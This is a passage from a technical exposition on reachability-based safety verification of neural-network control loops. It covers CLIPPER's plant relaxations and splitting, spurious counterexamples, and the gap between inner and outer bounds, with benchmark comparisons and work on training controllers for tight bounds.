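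The network's units already have linear relaxations, so the plant needs them too. CLIPPER places a grid over the possible values of the variables and takes a lower bound L(p) and an upper bound U(p) at each grid point p. Joining these values gives a piecewise-linear enclosure of the plant's nonlinear term. For any chosen slope a, the linear function a·x + b lies below the whole enclosure if

b = min over all grid points p of (L(p) − a·p).

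The maximum of U(p) − a·p gives an upper function in the same way. Both functions are valid for every slope, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes by gradient descent, as with the slope α of a ReLU unit.

Take a loop that maps x to x², with x between 0 and 1 and grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The straight line between neighbouring grid points lies above x² by at most 0.0625, so we can set U(p) = p² and L(p) = p² − 0.0625. With slope 1, the formulas give

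x − 0.3125 ≤ x² ≤ x.

Splitting at 0.5 gives each half its own slope and reduces the distance between the two lines from 0.3125 to 0.0625. On the left half, for example, 0.5x − 0.0625 ≤ x² ≤ 0.5x.

The search then splits the problem until every piece is certified or a counterexample appears, as it does for a network alone. But here a split can divide the range of a state variable at any time step, as well as the input range of a unit in the network. CLIPPER uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each split would help, and chooses the one with the highest estimate.

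### Counterexamples that the real loop does not follow

Suppose next states below −0.1 are unsafe in the example. Before any split, the lower line allows a next state of −0.3125 from x = 0. The real loop's next state from x = 0 is 0, which is safe, so this counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only in the relaxed model. After the split, the lowest next state the relaxed model allows is −0.0625 on the left half and 0.1875 on the right half. Both are above −0.1, so the search verifies the property.

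At each step, a path in the relaxed model can take any state between the lower and upper bounds, so a relaxed path into the unsafe set may not be a real trajectory. The tool has to check it by simulating the real plant and network from the same starting state, with the same disturbances if there are any. If the simulation is safe, it rules out only that one trajectory, and the piece still needs a proof or another split.

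### A search without a verdict

The algorithm of Akinwande and colleagues can return only "verified" or a counterexample, and it may never stop. Suppose that only next states below −0.01 are unsafe. The left half still has a lower bound of −0.0625, and its grid has no interior point where it can be split. Further splits along the grid cannot help, because they can only recover the piecewise-linear enclosure, which already goes down to −0.0625. The analysis needs a finer grid. With grid points h apart, the slack is h²/4, so a spacing of 0.2 or less is enough.

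If every next state below 0 is unsafe, the loop is safe, because x² is never negative. But h²/4 is positive for every spacing h, so this kind of enclosure always dips below 0 next to x = 0. The search can neither certify that piece nor find a counterexample in it, so in practice it stops at a time or memory limit and the property remains undecided.

### Results in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on twelve instances from nine of the competition's benchmarks. They replaced each differential equation with forward Euler steps, which move the state in a straight line for one time step. They count ten instances as solved. CLIPPER verified the property in six of these, in times from 0.5 seconds for cruise control to 865 seconds for the standard navigation controller. In the other four the property fails, and "solved" means only that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. Neither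 CLIPPER nor any of the other tools decided the quadrotor and docking spacecraft instances. Akinwande and colleagues describe both properties as true, but their evidence is that no sampled trajectory violated them.

CORA solved eight instances by the same count and gave the smallest final sets on six, while CLIPPER did so on two. CLIPPER was much faster than two earlier solvers that encode the plant and the network in a MILP. On the unicycle, it took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 and 16,348 for the other two. CORA took 13 seconds, probably because the unicycle's reachable set rotates and CORA's polynomial zonotopes follow the rotation better than boxes.

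In all twelve instances, CLIPPER split only states, not the network's units. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 units were unstable, so most of the slack came from the plant. With 96 pieces, splitting states at later steps gave final sets 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control than splitting only the starting set.

For the four violated properties, Akinwande and colleagues switched off the other tools' search for violations and measured how long each tool took to compute the sets. These results therefore do not show how quickly CLIPPER finds a counterexample.

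Of the four benchmarks with violations, only the airplane also violates its property in continuous time. The competition tools verified the other three, the single pendulum and two TORA controllers, with the original equations and control periods.

The Euler steps explain the TORA violations. Without the weak coupling to the rotating weight, the cart's equations keep x₁² + x₂² constant, but an Euler step of length 0.5 multiplies it by 1 + 0.5² = 1.25. Over ten steps, the cart's distance from its rest state, in position and velocity together, roughly triples from about 0.88 to about 2.7. The goal lies within 0.92 of the rest state, and the coupling is too weak to bring the cart back.

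A smaller error is enough for the pendulum. If the rod starts at 1.175 with velocity 0.2 and accelerates towards the vertical at a constant 2.2, its angle after half a second is exactly 1. Ten Euler steps give 1.03, because each step uses the velocity at its start. A violation in a discretised model therefore needs to be replayed on the continuous plant, as does one in a relaxed model.

### Cameras instead of states

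The competition's controllers have at most about a thousand units. Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to a car that has to brake before an obstacle, with a controller that works from camera images. A second network generates the images from the distance to the obstacle. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulation found safety violations in 3,463 cells, and bounds on up to three control steps at a time verified another 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided.

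CLIPPER's analysis settled 1,116 of these cells. For 1,105 of them, it was enough to show that the car cannot reach the obstacle even if it never brakes, because drag slows it down in time. Only 11 cells required bounds on the network. The other 2,752 are still undecided after experiments that took 120 hours of GPU time. Akinwande and colleagues expect that these cells will need splits on the network's units, which CLIPPER allows but did not use on any system they tested.

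## Whether the gap tells a faulty controller from loose bounds

In the 2,752 cells that CLIPPER left undecided, the car may hit the obstacle, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it doesn't. An inner bound would limit how far the car could overshoot, but might not show which explanation is right.

### What a gap implies

Suppose that a quantity such as a height must never exceed a limit c, and let M be the largest value it truly reaches. The outer bound gives a number U that M cannot exceed. The inner bound gives a number L that the quantity certainly reaches, so L ≤ M. The property is undecided when

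L ≤ c < U.

If the controller is safe, M lies between L and c, so its safety margin is at most c − L. If it is unsafe, M lies between c and U, so the quantity exceeds the limit by at most U − c. Either way, M is within U − L of the limit.

A narrow gap is useful even when the property stays undecided. Suppose a drone must stay below 10 metres, and its greatest height is between 9.98 and 10.01 metres. The designer then has a proof that the drone never rises above 10.01 metres, which may be acceptable, and knows that this controller does not leave a margin of half a metre. The designer would learn very little from bounds of 6 and 14 metres, because the drone might stay 4 metres below the limit or rise 4 metres above it.

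Further analysis of the gap cannot remove this ambiguity, because finding the cause of the failure requires deciding whether the property holds. If M is at most c, a tight enough outer bound would verify the controller, so the bounds are the cause. If M is above c, no sound outer bound can verify the controller, so the controller is the cause. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) starts from the same two possibilities.

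### One gap, two limits

In the earlier example, the loop's next state is f(x) = x − 0.5 tanh(x), with x between −1 and 1. The mean-value bounds on its largest next state are 0.5 and 0.79, and the true value is 0.619. The loop is therefore safe if the limit is 0.7 but unsafe if it is 0.6. In both cases the gap is 0.29 and the bounds leave the property undecided.

Two loops can also share the same bounds and limit but differ in safety. The mean-value bounds use only the value at the centre, which is 0 here, and the smallest and largest slopes, 0.5 and 0.79. Another loop could have the same value at the centre and a slope of 0.79 everywhere except a narrow dip to 0.5. It would have the same bounds, but its largest next state would be just under 0.79. With a limit of 0.65, the tanh loop is safe and the other loop is not.

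Splitting the starting interval tightens the bound. On [0, 1], the value at the centre is 0.269 and the slope is at most 0.79, so the next state is at most 0.269 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.664. Because f is symmetric about the origin, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.126 for states starting in [−1, 0]. Both bounds are below 0.7, so the loop meets the limit. The table gives the results of further splitting.

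| Equal cells in [−1, 1] | Inner bound on the maximum | Outer bound on the maximum | Limit 0.7 | Limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.790 | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.664 | verified | undecided |
| 4 | 0.584 | 0.630 | verified | undecided |
| 8 | 0.611 | 0.622 | verified | refuted |

The outer bound never falls below 0.619, however fine the cells, so it cannot show on its own whether the state stays within the limit of 0.6. With eight or more cells, the inner bound proves that the state can exceed 0.6. Simulating one step from x = 1 is enough to prove this, since the next state is 0.619.

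The slope is never below 0.5, so f increases throughout the interval and is largest at x = 1. Simulating that state accurately determines both limits. With several starting variables, the same argument works whenever each slope keeps its sign over the whole box, and the signs then determine which corner gives the largest value. In a closed loop the signs can change during the run, so the corner that gives the largest value may change too.

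Random simulation is less reliable. Only starting states above about 0.976 break the limit of 0.6, and they make up 1.2% of the interval. There is about a 29% chance that none of a hundred random starting states falls in that range.

### How much slack the failure needs

The gap is the sum of the outer slack, U − M, and the inner slack, M − L, but only the outer slack can make a safe controller fail verification. In the tanh loop, the outer slack is 0.171 and the inner slack is 0.119. In B1 with the sigmoid controller, nearly all of the gap is inner slack, so judging the outer bound by the gap would mean rejecting a good bound.

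Simulation limits how much of the gap can be outer slack. If m is the largest simulated value, the true maximum M is at least m, so the outer slack, U − M, is at most U − m. If the controller is safe, M is at most the limit c, so the outer slack is at least U − c. When a slack that large is implausible, the controller is the more likely cause.

For system B5, Huang and colleagues set the goal that x₁ end between −0.4 and −0.28. With the tanh controller, the 2022 outer bound by Goubault and Putot is [−0.424, −0.381]. The controller reaches the goal from every starting state only if the 56% of this interval below −0.4 is slack, meaning that no trajectory ends there. Verisig 2.0 gives nearly the same interval, so that much slack seems unlikely, and the controller probably misses the goal from some starting states. With the sigmoid controller, the outer bound is [−0.461, −0.419], which lies entirely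 outside the goal, so every trajectory misses and no inner bound is needed to refute the property. This comparison assumes that both papers used the same networks. The papers also print B5's first equation differently, presumably because of a misprint.

### Changing one part of the analysis

In the earlier cases, the width of the gap never identified the cause of a failure. B1's inner bound passed 1, which showed that the system broke the limit. A backward analysis showed that the ground robot was safe, and second tools settled several competition benchmarks. These cases suggest a more direct test, which is to change one part of the analysis while keeping the controller, the plant, the starting states and the property fixed. The true reachable set stays the same, so any change in the verdict must come from the analysis.

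Changing the integration step while keeping the control period fixed isolates the errors that come from enclosing the plant's motion and simplifying the reachable set. Huang and colleagues' goal for B1 is to have x₁ between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.3 at time 7. In 2019, neither ReachNN nor Verisig could determine whether the tanh controller met this goal. The table compares the goal with the outer bounds that Goubault and Putot published in 2022 for a tanh controller of the same size.

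| Outer bound at time 7 | x₁ | x₂ | Inside the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINO, step 0.05 | [0.013, 0.135] | [0.181, 0.232] | yes |
| RINO, step 0.01 | [−0.046, 0.193] | [0.096, 0.315] | no |
| Verisig 2.0 | [0.020, 0.123] | [0.133, 0.281] | yes |
| ReachNN* | [−0.016, 0.160] | [0.079, 0.333] | no |

Verisig 2.0 and RINO with the larger step both prove that the controller reaches the goal, so the other two bounds leave the property undecided only because they are loose. RINO produced no inner bound at either step, so the gap between inner and outer bounds could not have shown that looseness was the cause.

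Comparing outer bounds from two tools can show a minimum amount of slack, but it rarely identifies the source, because the tools differ in many parts at once. Both bounds contain the true set, so their intersection does too. For B2 with the sigmoid controller, RINO's interval for x₁ is 0.042 wide and Verisig's is 0.112. For x₂, RINO's is 0.097 wide and Verisig's is 0.059. In each variable, the narrower interval lies inside the wider one, so at least 62% of Verisig's interval for x₁ and at least 40% of RINO's for x₂ is slack. Taking the narrower interval for each variable gives a box with 40% less area than RINO's.

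**The partition of the starting set.** Splitting isolates the slack that arises because the analysis treats a wide set of states all at once. Every starting state lies in some cell, so the union of the cells' outer bounds contains the whole reachable set. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a bound that separates two contributions for an interval method without disturbances. The distance from an end of the computed interval to any real trajectory at time t is at most

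e^(rt) w + ℓ ε (e^(rt) − 1)/r.

Here w is the starting width, r is the fastest rate at which the computed interval can expand, ε is the largest error in the network's bounds, and ℓ measures how strongly the control affects the plant. With r = 0.5, t = 5, w = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 1, the starting width contributes 1.22 and the network error 1.12. Halving w alone reduces the total from 2.34 to 1.73 but leaves the network error's contribution at 1.12. To reduce that contribution, the analyst has to bound the network again over each smaller cell. The formula bounds the size of the whole interval, which includes the real spread of the trajectories as well as the slack.

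Harapanahalli and colleagues varied the splitting for the plant and for the network bounds separately, on a vehicle with four state variables and a controller with two layers of 100 ReLU units. Each cut halves a cell in all four variables, which gives 16 cells after one cut and 256 after two. With 256 cells for the plant but network bounds for only the 16 larger ones, the final box had a volume of 1.988. Bounding the network again for all 256 cells reduced the volume to 0.803, so the coarser network bounds accounted for at least 59% of the larger volume. The extra bounding raised the running time from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds.

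Partitioning can matter even more than this. On a double integrator, the method that Everett and colleagues published in 2021 gave a final area of 0.15 with 4 starting cells and 0.010 with 16, so at least 93% of the larger area was slack. Harapanahalli and colleagues split cells only where and when they grow too wide, and got 0.0075 in about a quarter of the time the 16 cells took. Splitting has limits, though, as with the ground robot that can pass the obstacle on either side.

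Replacing the network's linear relaxation with an exact MILP or hybrid zonotope encoding shows how much of the gap comes from that relaxation. If the plant is linear and the set representation is exact, there is no other source of slack, which is why the exact backward sets for the double integrator settled a question that could not be settled with boxes. With a nonlinear plant, a remaining failure may still come from the plant's enclosure. Exact encoding would probably have helped little on CLIPPER's unicycle, because nearly all of the controller's units were stable.

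Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a value instead of propagating sets. The value is the smallest signed distance to the unsafe set along the worst trajectory from that state, so it is positive if the state is safe and negative if the trajectory enters the unsafe set. Calculating it requires the controller's output at each state, so if the controller sees the true state, the method only has to run the network there. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* considers controllers with noisy sensors, where one true state can lead to many outputs. For simple controllers, the method can find the worst output exactly, and then it also returns the disturbance and sensor error that cause a violation. For a neural network, it encloses the possible outputs in a box, and the result becomes more conservative the more the box exceeds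 the true outputs. Even the smallest possible box can be too large, because it lets two controls vary independently when they actually move together.

For a limit such as the one in B1, smaller time steps, finer partitions and better tools for outer bounds can only prove that the controller is safe. To prove it unsafe, one can compute a guaranteed enclosure of a single trajectory from the corner of the initial set that looks worst. If that trajectory stays below the limit, the property remains undecided unless the slopes show that no other starting state can do worse.

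Removing one source of slack at a time can mislead when several add up. Suppose the outer bound exceeds the limit by 0.1, and the plant's enclosure and the network's relaxation each contribute 0.06 of slack. Removing either one leaves the bound 0.04 above the limit, so an analyst might conclude that the controller is unsafe. Removing both puts the bound 0.02 below the limit, which verifies that the controller is safe.

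### Safe controllers that are hard to bound

Faulty controllers and loose bounds are not fully separate explanations for a gap, because the controller affects how loose the bounds are. Huang and colleagues show this with a pendulum on a cart. The original controller is a ReLU network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 874.5, so its output changes by at most 874.5 per unit of change in its input. ReachNN's bounds became too large to use by the tenth of 25 control steps, even though the simulated trajectories continued normally.

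The theory behind ReachNN explains why. If a network with Lipschitz constant K has m inputs, the error of its polynomial approximation is at most

(K/2) × √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) × (widest side of the box of states),

where dᵢ is the degree of the polynomial in the i-th input. The bound grows in proportion to K but shrinks only with the square root of the degree.

Huang and colleagues then trained a new network to imitate the original one, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant K. The new network's constant was at most 14.7, about 59 times smaller than the original's. ReachNN would need a degree about 3,500 times as high to get the same error bound for the original network. It can instead estimate the error from samples, but the number of grid points per input must grow in proportion to K. With four inputs, the original network would need about 12 million times as many samples for the same precision.

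The new controller performed about as well in simulation, and ReachNN bounded it tightly. However, the networks differed in architecture as well as Lipschitz constant. The original had five layers, some with only one or two units, and the new one had three layers of 50 units. Both Lipschitz constants are also computed upper bounds, so part of the difference between them may come from the estimates. A proof about the new controller does not settle whether the original was safe, but the designer no longer needs to know, because the new controller can replace it.

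Controller size is another obstacle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that bounds become highly conservative as controller networks grow, and that such methods are practical only up to hundreds of units. For a motion planner with millions of units, it leaves the planner unverified and verifies a small controller that follows the planned path.

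### Training for tight bounds

Huang and colleagues made their controller easier to verify after the first analysis had failed. Chaudhury and colleagues instead run the verifier during training. At every training step, their algorithm uses CROWN's fast linear bounds to compute a box around the reachable states at each time. The training loss includes the total volume of these boxes, along with terms for reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles. Since the bounds are differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the network to shrink the boxes.

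One experiment compared two unicycle controllers whose training differed only in the weight on the volume term, which was 0.05 for one and 4 for the other. In simulation the two behaved almost identically, but the boxes for the controller with the larger weight were much tighter. Since the verifier and the plant were also the same, this is the clearest evidence that looseness can come from the controller and not only from the method. However, the experiment covers only one pair of controllers and uses samples in place of the true reachable sets.

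A second experiment used a controller that is linear in the state, trained with the same kind of loss. All its simulated trajectories avoided the obstacles, but its boxes overlapped one of them. A neural network with three small hidden layers reached the goal with boxes that cleared both obstacles. Replacing a network with a simpler controller therefore does not always make verification easier.

Tight bounds can also prove properties that hold forever. Chaudhury and colleagues found a unicycle controller whose bounding box at step 23 lies inside its box at step 22, so every state in the earlier box stays in it at every later step. The box was about 5.5 by 1 in position and the goal region was 1 by 1, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside. Simulations often suggest that such a set exists near the goal, but loose bounds can prevent a proof.

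Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, want to avoid repeatedly training a controller, failing to certify it and retraining it. Their method penalises large outer bounds, and it gradually lengthens the time horizon and enlarges the disturbances to keep training stable. It can train the plant model in the same way as the controller. A plant model that is easy to bound may be less faithful to the physical system, so its prediction error matters as much as the tightness of the bounds.

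This kind of training may make the gap less informative, because a penalty on the volume of the outer bound favours loops that draw states together. In such loops the slope-based inner bounds shrink or disappear, as they did for B1. A controller trained this way could have a tight outer bound and no inner bound.

### What a refutation applies to

A refutation proves that the closed loop violates the property for some allowed starting state, but not that the network needs to change. In the tanh example, the loop breaks the limit of 0.6 only from starting states above about 0.976. If the system can never start there, the designer can shrink the starting set to [−1, 0.97], and the same controller is safe.

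A violation in a learned plant model may come from an error in the model, as the single pendulum's violation came from the Euler steps. The designer should repeat the violating run in a more accurate simulator or on the machine before retraining the controller.

Sometimes no controller could keep the system safe. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* describes how to calculate the states from which, whatever the controls, some disturbance leads to failure. If a violating starting state is in this set, retraining cannot guarantee safety from it. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a maximum braking rate of 4 metres per second squared needs at least 12.5 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 10 metres ahead, the car will hit it however the controller brakes, so the designer has to lower the speed, fit stronger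 brakes or detect the obstacle earlier.
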